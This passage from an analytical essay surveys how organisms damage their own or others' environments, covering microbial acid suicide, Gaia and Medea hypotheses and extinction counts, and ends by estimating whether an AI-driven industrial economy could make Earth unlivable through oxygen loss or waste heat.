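For *Ecological suicide in microbes* (2018), Ratzke, Denk and Gore grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in liquid with 1 percent glucose, which is within the range of carbohydrate in real soil. As the bacteria multiplied, they released organic acids that lowered the pH from 7 to about 4. This made the liquid about a thousand times more acidic, which *Paenibacillus* cannot survive. The population went straight from growth to decline, and after 24 hours the researchers found no living cells in samples spread on fresh plates. The count would have missed any cell that needed more than two days to form a colony.

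To check that acid was the cause, the team added phosphate, a buffer that absorbs acid. With 10 millimoles of phosphate per litre every culture died, with 14 the bacteria died more slowly, and with 100 they survived. At 26 millimoles the result depended on the starting density, which the team varied about a thousandfold. Dense cultures died within a day, while sparse ones grew. Crowded populations normally level off when food or space runs short, but these died out completely.

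Limiting the bacteria's growth could save them. Cultures with very little glucose stayed sparse and survived, but a concentration of about 0.2 percent was enough to kill a culture. Moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt also rescued the population, although larger doses killed it. The team counted survivors after 24 hours, so some of these treatments may only have delayed the collapse.

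To find out how common this is, the team started with 119 strains from a single grain of soil and tested 21 of those that changed the pH most. Five died with little buffer and lived with more. Four grew more slowly with little buffer, eleven were largely unaffected, and one did better. The often-quoted figure of about a quarter therefore applies only to the strongest pH-changers, and the five are about 4 percent of the original 119. Another laboratory has also seen the effect. *Two-tiered mutualism improves survival and competitiveness of cross-feeding soil bacteria* describes a *Bacillus* strain that lowered the pH of its medium from 7.0 to 4.1, after which almost all of its cells died within two days.

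Ratzke and colleagues speculate that evolution permits this because a bacterium that eats quickly keeps the whole benefit, while all its neighbours share the acid. A slower eater would lose that benefit and die anyway. But restraint does evolve in some cases. Several species of *Burkholderia* can sense crowding and switch to a metabolism that avoids the problem, and mutants that have lost this ability destroy themselves.

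### Taking another species along

Ratzke and Gore (2018), in *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, grew pairs of bacterial species together. In one pair, *Lactobacillus plantarum* makes acid and thrives in it, while *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* turns urea into ammonia, which makes the liquid alkaline, and prefers alkaline conditions. They mixed the two in proportions from 1 to 99 percent and moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid every day. The species that began in the majority eliminated the other. When they left out the glucose and urea, the pH stayed steady and the two species lived together.

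Each species improved its own surroundings with the same change that killed its rival, so this is not pure by-product harm, even though neither was attacking the other. *Pseudomonas veronii* is a clearer example because it makes its surroundings alkaline although it prefers acid. When grown with *L. plantarum*, it killed both itself and *L. plantarum*. With extra buffer, *P. veronii* survived and eliminated *L. plantarum* through ordinary competition instead.

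*P. veronii* killed every member of another population with its waste, and one sound case like this is enough to show that such a wipeout is possible. However, the cultures held only a fifth of a millilitre, and constant shaking gave every cell the same conditions, so there was no refuge. Both species still live elsewhere.

### Growth, buffering and tolerance

Ratzke and Gore predicted these outcomes with a simple model. Apart from a term for crowding, a population's growth depends on

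e^(−(p − p₀)²/σ²) − δ,

where p is the acidity on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 10, p₀ is the acidity the species likes best, σ is its tolerance and δ is the maximum death rate. The population shrinks when the expression is negative. With the values in the paper, σ = 4 and δ = 0.5, that happens once the acidity is more than

4 × √(ln 2) ≈ 3.3

units from the ideal. Doubling the tolerance doubles the safe distance. Meanwhile each species pushes the acidity up or down in proportion to its numbers, so a population dies if it pushes the acidity out of its safe range and nothing pushes it back in time.

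Buffering slows the change in pH. By phosphate chemistry, a buffer with 10 millimoles of phosphate per litre absorbs about 4 millimoles of acid per litre between pH 7 and pH 4, and one with 100 millimoles absorbs about 40. Fermenting 1 percent glucose entirely to lactic acid would produce about 110 millimoles per litre, so even the stronger buffer could run out. Ratzke and Gore found that extra buffer often changed the final pH only slightly and saved the bacteria by delaying the pH change.

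How long the buffer delays the die-off depends on how fast the population grows. If the population and its acid output double every hour, ten times as much buffer lasts only about 3.3 hours longer, because 3.3 doublings make a tenfold increase. If doubling takes three hours, the same increase in buffer adds about ten hours. In a sealed vessel, slower growth may only postpone the die-off, since the sugar can still become acid. Slower growth saves the population when something renews the surroundings in the meantime, as the daily supply of fresh liquid did in some of these experiments. Volcanic gases renewed the air in much the same way before the Great Oxidation Event.

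Other species can also renew the surroundings. *Serratia marcescens* produces acid, which kept *P. veronii* from making the liquid too alkaline, and both survived. In the same way, a partner species kept the *Bacillus* strain from killing itself. *Stress-induced metabolic exchanges between complementary bacterial types underly a dynamic mechanism* describes communities that stop growing when their surroundings become too acidic, remove the acid together by exchanging nutrients, and then recover.

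Mild harm of this kind is very common. In *Systematic profiling of growth interactions in human gut microbiome species*, Buyanbadrakh, Baland and colleagues (2026) grew gut bacteria in filtered medium left over from growing 36 strains. In a third of the pairs, one strain at least halved the other's growth without being affected itself. In about 8 percent, each strain harmed the other. Some of the one-sided harm could have come from used-up food, which would make it competition rather than poisoning. But correcting only the pH in 56 pairs removed most of the inhibition, so acid was the main cause in those pairs. None of this amounts to extinction, since gut bacteria routinely slow one another's growth and still share the same gut.

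### Blooms and dead zones

Algae produce the most familiar natural cases. In the summer of 2022, the microscopic alga *Prymnesium parvum* multiplied in the Oder, a river on the border of Germany and Poland, when the water was warm, low and unusually salty from industrial discharges. Its toxins killed hundreds of tonnes of fish. In the Gulf of Mexico, another alga, *Karenia brevis*, causes "red tides" that kill fish and manatees. These toxins may be more than waste, since *Prymnesium* can feed on other microbes that it poisons, and toxins may also deter animals that graze on algae. The fish deaths, however, are usually incidental.

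Oxygen-starved water is a clearer example of by-product harm. Every spring the Mississippi carries farm fertiliser into the Gulf, where it feeds algae. When the algae decay, they use up oxygen, as may have happened in the Devonian sea. By summer the bottom water often holds less than 2 milligrams of oxygen per litre, the usual threshold for a dead zone and about a quarter of the amount in ordinary surface seawater. Fish and shrimp that can swim away leave, but many clams and worms suffocate.

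Such events rarely eliminate a species because they rarely cover its whole range. In 2008 the marine scientists Robert Diaz and Rutger Rosenberg counted more than 400 dead zones with a combined area of about 245,000 square kilometres, which is roughly the size of the United Kingdom but less than 0.1 percent of the ocean. Many are also seasonal. Autumn storms mix oxygen back into the Gulf's bottom water, and larvae drift in from outside. Blooms end when the nutrients run out or the water cools, and the fish species that died in the Oder also live in other rivers.

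A species confined to one lake or spring has no such reserve. *Stankovicia baicaliiformis*, a snail known only from Lake Ohrid in the Balkans, needs firm ground, and human by-products, in the form of pollution and fine silt, have been spoiling its habitat. Nobody has found it since 2003. According to Fräßdorf's *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct* (2026), it is now officially "possibly extinct", and any survivors probably number fewer than 50 adults.

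### How many species have humans eliminated?

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the standard record, the Red List. Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the list covered 180,090 species and classed 50,633 of them, or 28 percent, as threatened. Far fewer are known to be extinct. An earlier edition, cited by ThePrint, counted 902 extinctions among 128,918 species, plus 80 species that survived only in captivity or cultivation. The total has grown a little since, including 15 animals added in July 2026.

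Those 902 species are 0.7 percent of the ones assessed, compared with 70 percent or more of marine species in the great extinctions of the past. But the record goes back only to the year 1500. Over five centuries the rate is

902 ÷ (128,918 × 500) ≈ 14 extinctions per million species per year,

and common estimates of the normal rate run from about 0.1 to 2. The calculation is rough, because the IUCN has assessed less than a tenth of the species that biologists have named, and not a random tenth. For this reason Our World in Data's *Share of species threatened with extinction* (2026) gives percentages only for groups in which the IUCN has assessed more than 80 percent of species. Some losses also go unnoticed for a long time. Three of the mammals added in July 2026 had no scientific description until 2023, and the latest known specimens were at least 60 years old.

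Habitat conversion is the leading pressure on species today. In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity research, concluded that land-use change had harmed nature on land and in fresh water more than anything else since 1970, including hunting, pollution and climate change. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reports that more than half of bird species are in decline, and The Wildlife Society's *Half of world's bird species in decline* gives the main cause as habitat loss from deforestation, farming and logging.

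Past extinctions had somewhat different causes. IPBES reported in 2023 that invasive species had contributed to 60 percent of recorded extinctions and were the only cause in 16 percent. Six of the July 2026 additions are small Australian marsupials, and cats and foxes that settlers brought in are among the main reasons Australia has lost so many mammals. Foxes got food by eating the last bettongs, but people gained nothing from it, so this fits by-product harm better than the other two categories.

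The other nine additions are fish, snails and a moth. The table sorts them by the causes Fräßdorf gives, several of which are only probable. Water extraction counts as habitat conversion because people gain the water.

| Species | What happened | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Long-spine bream, Türkiye and Syria | People drained its lake and wetlands | Habitat conversion |
| Diyarbakir spined loach, Türkiye | Dams altered its river | Habitat conversion |
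| Sevan trout, Armenia | The lake fell and spawning grounds disappeared | Habitat conversion |
| Akstafa spring roach, Azerbaijan | Farming and livestock degraded its springs | Habitat conversion, perhaps with by-product harm |
| *Eupithecia ogilviata*, a moth, Azores | People destroyed much of its habitat | Habitat conversion |
| *Mercuria maceana*, a snail, Spain | Barcelona's port, industry and Olympic building works replaced its habitat | Habitat conversion |
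| *Belgrandiella boetersi*, a snail, Austria | Waterworks took its groundwater | Habitat conversion |
| Parreys' thermal snail, Romania | Groundwater extraction dried up its lake | Habitat conversion |
| *Theodoxus valentinus*, a snail, Spain | Water extraction, pollution and invasive species | Habitat conversion and by-product harm |

Parreys' thermal snail has the best documented extinction. It lived only in Lake Pețea, a lake fed by warm springs, and by 2014 people had pumped out so much groundwater that the lake almost vanished. The wild snails were gone by September of that year. Biologists had collected some to breed in captivity, but the attempt failed and the last one died in June 2016. Nobody wanted the snail to die out. Its extinction is much better evidence for the possibility claim than the Great Oxidation Event, because we know which species was lost and when the cause occurred.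 However, the snail died out because people took the water it needed, not because they poisoned it.

A refuge can be easy to miss, even in a small lake. The IUCN listed *Graecoanatolica macedonica*, a snail from Lake Dojran in the Balkans, as extinct in 2000 after the lake's water level had fallen for decades. Searchers later found shells that suggest a few snails survived where groundwater still seeped in. The species is no longer listed as extinct, though nobody has confirmed a living snail.

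Direct killing caused the most dramatic declines among large animals, but some of the best recoveries followed. Hunters killed hundreds of thousands of sei whales in the twentieth century, leaving about 15,000 adults by the mid-1970s. Since the hunting bans of the late 1970s, the number has risen to around 45,000, still 50 to 70 percent below its 1956 level. Hunters had also eliminated the Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, from the wild by the 1970s. The species survived in captivity, and more than 1,200 adults now live in the wild again.

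It is harder to show that pollution alone has wiped out species. The best place to look is fresh water, where waste collects and many species have tiny ranges. In the first global assessment of freshwater mussels and snails, about 220 of 5,586 species (4 percent) were already extinct, compared with 0.4 percent of other freshwater animals. Tierwelt lists pollution and water extraction, especially by farms, as the greatest threats to the group. The two often occur together and make each other worse, since a shrinking river dilutes less waste. Nobody has worked out how many of the 220 would have survived if people had taken the water but kept it clean, so the number of species that human waste alone has eliminated is unknown.

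## How often does life make its planet unfit for other life?

Of about fifteen major innovations in the history of life, only the spread of deep-rooted trees plausibly started a mass extinction that is documented in fossils. Researchers have linked five of the fifteen to a mass extinction in some way, so the share that caused one is between 0 and 33 percent. Using other defensible lists, the share could be as high as 80 percent.

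The likelihood claim depends partly on how often life makes its planet unfit for other life, and two hypotheses imply very different answers. The Gaia hypothesis holds that life tends to keep the Earth habitable, while the Medea hypothesis holds that life tends to damage the conditions it depends on.

### Gaia and Daisyworld

The chemist James Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis in the early 1970s with Lynn Margulis, who later co-wrote the book that popularised the "oxygen holocaust". *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (Hermida and Okasha, 2025) quotes the 1974 version, which held that life soon gained control of its surroundings and has since maintained "homeostasis by and for the biosphere". Homeostasis means keeping conditions steady, as a body keeps its temperature. Lovelock (1989) conceded that the early wording was sometimes poetic, and restated the idea as the theory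 that life and its surroundings evolve together as one tightly coupled process.

The Gaia hypothesis, like the comparison with AI, relies on by-products. Lenton (2025) writes in *The evolution of Gaia(s)* that the hypothesis's supporters came to agree that regulation of the environment must come mainly from by-products of metabolisms that evolved for other reasons, such as oxygen from photosynthesis and carbon dioxide from respiration. A by-product can stabilize the environment or wreck it, depending on how the change affects the organisms that caused it.

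Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, showed how a by-product can have a steadying effect on Daisyworld, an imaginary planet where only black and white daisies grow. It has no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect, and the soil never runs short of water or nutrients. Black daisies reflect 25 percent of sunlight, bare ground 50 percent and white daisies 75 percent, so black daisies are warmer than white ones. Both kinds die at the same rate, compete for the same bare ground and grow at a rate of

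1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²,

where T is their own temperature in degrees Celsius. Growth is fastest at 22.5°C and stops at 5°C and 40°C.

When the sun is weak, black daisies do better because they are warmer. As they spread, the planet absorbs more sunlight and warms up. When the sun is strong, white daisies spread and cool the planet. For both kinds to persist, they must grow equally fast, so one must be as far above 22.5°C as the other is below it. Their temperatures differ by 20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 10°C, so black daisies stay at 27.5°C and white daisies at 17.5°C, while the proportion of each changes with the strength of the sun.

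Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) report in *Daisyworld*, a review of 25 years of work on the model, that the two kinds of daisy coexist while the sun's output is between 0.75 and 1.38 times its standard value. As the sun brightens across that range, a bare planet would warm from about 6°C to 52°C. By their formula, the planet with daisies cools slightly, from about 26°C to 20°C.

This regulation can also fail suddenly. Watson and Lovelock's equations imply that white daisies survive alone until the sun reaches almost 1.6 times its standard output, and then all die. The bare planet is then above 60°C, so white daisies could not grow again until the sun had dimmed to about 1.2 times its standard output.

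Watson and Lovelock also reversed the effect of the black daisies by adding white clouds that form only over black daisies, so that both kinds cooled the planet. The white daisies died out because black daisies are warmer and so do better on a cold planet. The black daisies went on regulating the temperature alone. Even in the model that best illustrates Gaia, then, one species can eliminate another partly by changing the climate, while the planet stays habitable.

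### Objections to Gaia

Daisyworld is a special case because, as Wood and colleagues point out, a daisy changes its own temperature and the planet's in the same direction. They consider such a direct link between what helps an individual and its global effect uncommon in the real world. Cyanobacteria, for example, benefit from splitting water regardless of what the oxygen later does to the air. Other researchers have built versions of Daisyworld in which life disrupts or destroys regulation, but Wood and colleagues say those versions also rest on questionable assumptions.

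It also matters that the daisies' ideal temperature is fixed. Weber and Robinson, in *Daisyworld homeostasis and the earth system*, review versions in which the daisies adapt to the temperature around them, and conclude that such daisies no longer regulate it. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) answer that mutation and natural selection can widen the range over which regulation works, and that adaptation can help life persist through larger changes. But life can survive by adapting without keeping the planet as it was, and organisms that adapt too slowly would still die.

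The main objection to the Gaia hypothesis comes from evolutionary biology. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* quotes the biologist Ford Doolittle, who argued in 1981 that natural selection could have produced Gaia only if organisms that help to maintain it left more offspring than those that do not. They generally do not, because polluters benefit equally from a clean atmosphere. Selection could not have worked on whole biospheres either, since the Earth has only one and it does not reproduce. Doolittle has since argued that selection could act through survival alone. Hermida and Okasha accept this for a population of many lineages but not for a single biosphere, and think that the Earth's long habitability may be a lucky by-product. If they are right, past stability gives little reason to expect the next innovation to be safe.

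Lenton's defence is that random upheavals tend, on average, to leave life in states that are harder to upset, even without selection among biospheres. He compares the history of life to a gas particle that wanders at random through connected boxes of increasing size. If the boxes have volumes of 1, 10 and 100, the particle will eventually spend 100/111, or about 90 percent, of its time in the largest. A large, diverse biosphere corresponds to a large box because many different combinations of organisms can produce it. Lenton expects steps backwards along the way.

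### Medea and runaway change

In *The Medea Hypothesis* (2009), Peter Ward argued that life harms its own survival more often than it helps it. He named the hypothesis after Medea, who killed her children in Greek myth. In his account, complex organisms die as microbes repeatedly push the planet back towards the microbial state it has been in for most of its history. His examples include the Great Oxidation Event, the ice ages that accompanied it, and extinctions in which bacteria released hydrogen sulfide.

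The feedback behind Medea amplifies a change instead of opposing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that organisms remove enough greenhouse gas to cool a planet by 5°C. Ice spreads and reflects sunlight, and each degree of cooling leads to another half a degree. The total is then

5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 10°C.

If each degree of cooling caused at least one more degree, the cooling would continue until the planet froze over or some other process stopped it. Natural selection would not prevent this, because each organism shares the damage with all the others, as the acid-making soil bacteria do.

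Ward's case has its own weakness, because it lists disasters and leaves out the innovations that caused none. In several of the disasters, organisms probably worsened a crisis that volcanoes or a changing climate had started. Some of the damage also made later life possible. Animals and other large organisms rely on oxygen for energy, so the Great Oxidation Event is an odd example of life destroying the prospects of complex organisms.

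Both kinds of feedback can operate in the same world. Lenton describes the Flask model, in which simulated microbes consume some nutrients, excrete others and, as a side effect, change conditions such as temperature and acidity. Most communities become good at recycling nutrients. Occasionally, "rebel" microbes exploit a neglected resource, multiply and change conditions faster than the others can adapt, and everything dies. This happens less often over time because an established community leaves fewer unused resources for newcomers. In this model, the danger depends more on how many unused resources a new kind of organism finds than on whether organisms produce waste.

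### What repeated crises do

Crises may also leave the survivors better off. Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne (2024), in *What doesn't kill Gaia makes her stronger*, tested this with a simulation called the Tangled Nature Model. A string of 20 binary digits defines each species, allowing about a million. The program randomly sets which species help or harm each other, then repeatedly picks individuals to die or reproduce, with occasional mutations. Usually a small core of species dominates for a long time, until a newcomer upsets it and a different core takes over. The researchers call such an upheaval a quake.

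Arthur and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times. After 10,000 generations, they cut the number of individuals the environment could support to about a quarter, kept it there for another 10,000 generations, then restored it for 30,000 more. More runs ended in total extinction with this crisis than without it, but the worlds that survived ended with larger populations, on average, than the same worlds without a crisis. Arthur and colleagues consider even a 5 percent gain significant, because populations in the model normally take many thousands of generations to grow that much.

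Chance has more influence on small populations. By their formula, a species with 400 members typically fluctuates by about 4.5 percent, and one with 100 by about 9 percent. Random changes can therefore break up the core more easily during a crisis. If the new core supports only a small population, the world is more likely to die out, so the worlds that remain tend to have better cores.

A second crisis added to the gain when both crises were mild, but when both were severe it eliminated more worlds without any further gain. A crisis a tenth as long had less effect at the same severity and a similar effect at twice the severity. The team also compared one large refuge with four small ones that together could support the same population. The four small refuges led to more extinctions, because each held a population small enough to die out by chance, and to larger gains among the worlds that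 survived.

These results cannot show how often life causes a crisis, because the researchers imposed each crisis from outside. The model is also too abstract to reproduce the Earth's history, and its averages come from many histories, whereas the Earth has had only one. The model measures success by total population, and the average gain came from worlds in which the crisis caused a quake, meaning a change in the dominant species. A crisis can therefore increase the total population even if it wipes out the species that was dominant before it.

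### Planets without observers

Earth's record is weak evidence about how often life dies out completely, because nobody would be here to study it if that had happened on Earth. Extinction might be the usual outcome elsewhere. In *The Case for a Gaian Bottleneck* (2016), Chopra and Lineweaver proposed that life may begin on many wet, rocky planets but almost always dies out within about a billion years. They call this early loss a Gaian bottleneck.

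Chopra and Lineweaver argue that young planets have unstable climates. Warming puts more water vapour into the air, which traps heat and causes more warming, while cooling spreads ice, which reflects sunlight and causes more cooling. Rock weathering can offset these changes, but it works best on dry land, and they cite an estimate that land covered only 2 to 3 percent of Earth's surface as late as 2.5 billion years ago. They conclude that life has to start regulating greenhouse gases or the planet's reflectivity very quickly, and that it rarely does.

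In this account, planets become uninhabitable mostly through physical processes that life fails to counteract, whereas in Ward's account life itself does the damage. Even if the universe were full of planets where life died out at the bottleneck, that would therefore be weak evidence for the Medea hypothesis, and weaker evidence for a claim about expanding replicators.

Chopra and Lineweaver acknowledge that more land on the early Earth could have kept the climate steady without life, or that asteroid impacts alone could have killed life on most other planets. They find regulation by life plausible on Earth but say it might be rare elsewhere, just as historians can explain how English developed without expecting to find it on another planet.

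A simulation gives the idea some support. *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres* (2018) modelled planets where microbes affect the chemistry of the air, which in turn affects the temperature. The planets fell into five classes. One class had a clear bottleneck, with life either dying out quickly or surviving indefinitely. Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues (2025), in *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*, note that several of the other classes had no bottleneck, so the model shows that bottlenecks can occur but not that they are usual.

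Observers can exist only on planets where life survived. If life destroys itself on 990 of every 1,000 inhabited planets, observers on the other ten will still find a long, unbroken history of life. They will find the same thing if life destroys itself on only ten planets in 1,000. We therefore cannot tell from four billion years of life on Earth which case is closer to the truth. The Earth's record understates how often life destroys itself, but this does not mean that life usually does.

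This bias is much weaker for the loss of particular groups. The disappearance of the reef-building sponges of the Devonian did not prevent humans from evolving. Suppose that a disaster kills 80 percent of species at random, and that ten species alive at the time could each have led to observers. The chance that at least one of them survives is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Observers would then find such disasters in their planet's past about 89 percent as often as they happen. That figure falls if observers could come from only one species, but observers can still evolve after a disaster that leaves some species alive. The fossil record is therefore a less biased guide to the extinction of a single species, such as ours, than to the end of all life.

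Observer selection can also make a particular event look more common than it is. Humans need oxygen, so they were bound to find a rise in oxygen in their planet's past, even if such rises are rare. Donoghue and colleagues describe a model in which an early start to oxygen-producing photosynthesis removes phosphorus from circulation and can delay a Great Oxidation Event indefinitely. If the model is right, many planets with organisms like cyanobacteria might keep their old atmospheres and so have no observers like us.

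### A rough count

Any count has to start with a list of innovations that could have changed the world. Donoghue et al. and Lenton mention most of those below, and the rest come from episodes in earlier sections.

Ten are ways microbes get energy or nutrients: making methane from hydrogen, getting energy from dissolved iron, photosynthesizing without producing oxygen, fixing nitrogen, using sulfate to break down food, consuming methane, photosynthesizing with water, breathing oxygen, using nitrate instead of oxygen, and *Methanosarcina*'s efficient way of making methane from acetate. Five are broader changes: complex cells, the spread of cyanobacteria into the open ocean, burrowing and predatory animals, moss-like land plants, and deep-rooted trees.

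Nobody has shown conclusively that any of the fifteen innovations started a mass extinction. Trees are the only plausible case where fossils also document the loss of species. Counting every innovation that researchers have seriously proposed as a contributor would add photosynthesis that uses water, the acetate pathway, animals and moss-like plants.

The long list may miss some mass extinctions because ten of its innovations probably predate the first large fossils, about 575 million years ago. Without such fossils, researchers can't count the species lost after those innovations. Removing those ten leaves the acetate pathway, open-ocean cyanobacteria, animals, moss-like plants and trees.

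That short list is biased in the opposite direction. It includes the acetate pathway only because researchers have blamed it for an extinction, and it omits equally important innovations because nothing dramatic followed them. Flowering plants, grasses and diatoms (algae with glassy shells) all spread widely, and none is commonly blamed for a mass extinction. The last row of the table drops the acetate pathway and adds these three.

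| Innovations counted | Number | Shown to have started a mass extinction | Plausibly started one that fossils document | Proposed as a contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 15 | 0 | 1 (7%) | 5 (33%) |
| Only those since about 575 million years ago | 5 | 0 | 1 (20%) | 4 (80%) |
| The same, without the acetate pathway and with three uneventful cases | 7 | 0 | 1 (14%) | 3 (43%) |

The share of extinctions attributed to life depends more on what counts as a cause than on which list of extinctions is used. If life only has to have been proposed as a contributor, the share can exceed half, but that includes extinctions that volcanoes would probably have caused anyway. If life must plausibly have started the extinction, the share is 20 percent or less, which is too low to support "probably" in the likelihood claim.

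These figures are imprecise. Even if the right count were 0 of 15, a true rate of 18 percent would produce that result about one time in twenty, since 0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05. The innovations are also not independent trials, because trees could not have evolved without earlier plants.

The frequency would be close to zero if we counted every species that has ever lived. Billions of species have probably lived on Earth, and researchers have proposed only a handful of groups as causes of a mass extinction. That frequency is the right one for an ordinary new species, but it is of little use for estimating the risk from a new way of life that spreads across the planet.

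Lenton notes that researchers have tentatively linked the first two of the Big Five mass extinctions to land plants and attribute the other three to volcanoes or an impact. Organisms might therefore have had a leading role in two of the five, or 40 percent. This is not the share of innovations that cause great extinctions, because calculating that would also require counting the innovations that didn't cause one.

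The rate may also have changed over time. Lenton argues that upheavals caused by life should become rarer as the biosphere grows more diverse, and notes that ordinary extinction rates have fallen over roughly the past 500 million years. But he says it is hard to tell whether the whole system has become more stable, because outside disturbances have changed and many events have mixed causes. A falling rate would be less reassuring about an innovation that opened up a large untapped resource, as the rebels did in the Flask model.

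For a single species, the frequency of mass extinctions has to be combined with the chance of dying in one. If one innovation in fifteen starts an extinction that kills 80 percent of species, the average species has a

1/15 × 0.8 ≈ 5 percent

chance of dying out in this way after each major innovation. With the rate of one in five, the chance is 16 percent. Few species are average, however, and as the Late Devonian losses showed, a species' risk depends heavily on where it lives.

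## What could play the part of oxygen in an AI economy?

Machines could most plausibly make the Earth unlivable for humans by replacing farms with solar panels. That would take away a resource, whereas cyanobacteria released a poison. Among waste products, carbon dioxide is the closest parallel to the cyanobacteria's oxygen, but only if the machines burn a great deal of coal. Waste heat becomes dangerous if they rely on fusion or on power beamed from space. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* lists oxygen loss as a possible cause of extinction, but the loss would stay too small to kill anyone.

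An effect of machine industry is comparable to oxygen only if it harms humans, lets the machines keep running, and builds up faster than its sinks can remove it.

### Energy use today and possible growth

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts world energy supply at just over 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) in 2025, an average of about 19 trillion watts. Fossil fuels supplied 86 percent of it, and the total grew 1.7 percent in a year.

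AI accounts for very little of this. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts AI's share at 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 0.3 percent of all energy, and reports recent growth of about 15 percent a year. The figure seems to cover every data centre, so AI's own share was probably smaller. According to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), AI's demand could eventually approach 1 trillion watts, only about 5 percent of present energy use. A much larger effect would require machines that build more machines.

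*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such a system could grow. Binder took US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, replaced human labour with robots and computers, and calculated the fastest rate at which the industries could expand together. At that rate, output doubles about once a year, or closer to once every two years if electricity replaces fossil fuels. Growth would be slower at the start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again. *The Industrial Explosion* also estimates about one doubling a year for robot factories that use current physical technology.

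Yearly doubling is a fast case to test rather than a forecast, because actual growth is slower. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years, and that the supply of precision gearing currently limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year.

### Oxygen

Burning fuel removes oxygen from the air, and natural gas releases about 450 kilojoules for each mole of oxygen it uses. Burning enough gas to use up all 3.7 × 10¹⁹ moles in the air would release

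(3.7 × 10¹⁹) × 450,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ joules,

which is about 28,000 years of energy use at the 2025 rate. Coal releases nearer 400 kilojoules per mole, which gives 25,000 years. People would suffer long before the oxygen ran out. Losing half of it would make sea-level air like the air at about 5,500 metres, higher than any permanent town, but even that would take over 12,000 years.

Rapid growth makes these times much shorter. If all energy came from burning and its use doubled every year, the oxygen would last only about 14 years, but the fuel would run out first. *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology* (Keeling, Powell and colleagues, 2021) estimates that burning all the fossil fuel people might ever extract would use 5.8 × 10¹⁷ moles of oxygen, or 1.6 percent of the supply. Nachtrieb and Smith use a much larger figure for coal, which brings the total for coal, oil and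 gas to about 639,000 exajoules. Burning all of that would use about 4 percent of the oxygen.

Keeling and colleagues calculate that if photosynthesis stopped everywhere and all vegetation, soil and permafrost decayed, the air would lose only another 1.2 percent of its oxygen. With the larger fuel estimate included, the total loss would be about 5 percent, which would affect breathing about as much as moving from the coast to a town 450 metres up.

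*The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation* (Martin, McKenna and Livina, 2016) discusses a projection in which oxygen falls faster and faster, with potentially devastating effects on health. Keeling and colleagues reject that projection because it extends a curve fitted to recent measurements and ignores the limited supply of fuel. The measured loss of oxygen between 1991 and 2018 was about 0.05 percent.

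Machines could also remove oxygen by exposing fresh rock, because the iron in it rusts. Basalt typically contains about 8 percent iron oxide that can take up more oxygen. To use up all the oxygen in the air, machines would have to crush a layer of basalt about 300 metres thick over an area equal to all the world's land.

Smelting does the opposite by separating metal from oxygen. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of technical articles, estimates that a solar power system covering all land would need 164 billion tonnes of iron. Smelting that much would free about 2 × 10¹⁵ moles of oxygen, or 0.006 percent of the amount in the atmosphere, though today's furnaces release most of it as carbon dioxide.

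Low oxygen would harm few machines except those that burn fuel, and it would slow rust. Oxygen loss therefore meets the tolerance condition, but it is far too small to play the part that oxygen did.

### Heat

Almost all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate that this heat now averages 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added.

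The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. One percent of that is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 64 times present energy use. Energy use would reach this level in about 140 years if it grew 3 percent a year, and in six years if it doubled every year. Starting from AI's share alone, rather than total energy use, would add about eight doublings.

Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming from the rule that a planet gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If machines add a fraction q of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and the average surface temperature starts at 288 kelvin (15°C), the warming is

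288 × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1].

For q = 0.01 this gives 0.7°C. Balbi and Lingam regard such results as underestimates because the formula leaves out other climate changes, such as extra water vapour in warmer air. Heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as today's added greenhouse gases trap, so the eventual warming might be closer to 2°C.

The three danger levels in the table come from earlier research. A rapid warming of 6°C might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At 12°C of warming, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42°C of warming, the planet could begin to lose its water to space. The table shows when waste heat would cause each level of warming, according to the formula. Feedbacks could make each level arrive a doubling or two earlier.

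| Warming | Heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 3% growth | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | 1% | 64 | 140 | 6 |
| 6°C | 9% | 550 | 210 | 9 |
| 12°C | 18% | 1,130 | 240 | 10 |
| 42°C | 72% | 4,600 | 290 | 12 |

In a more extreme projection by Nachtrieb and Smith, waste heat brings the Earth's surface to boiling point in 67 years. But they apply AI's 15 percent growth rate to all human energy use. If they started from AI's actual share, reaching boiling point would take about 40 years longer. Economic output may also grow faster than energy use. Abbot and Malani, in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, describe a long dispute over such limits, in which one side argues that higher productivity and substitution can relax them.

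The amount of heat depends strongly on the energy source. A fusion plant that turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity adds 2.5 units of heat to the Earth for every unit of electricity. Power beamed from space adds at least one unit, because the sunlight it came from would otherwise have missed the planet.

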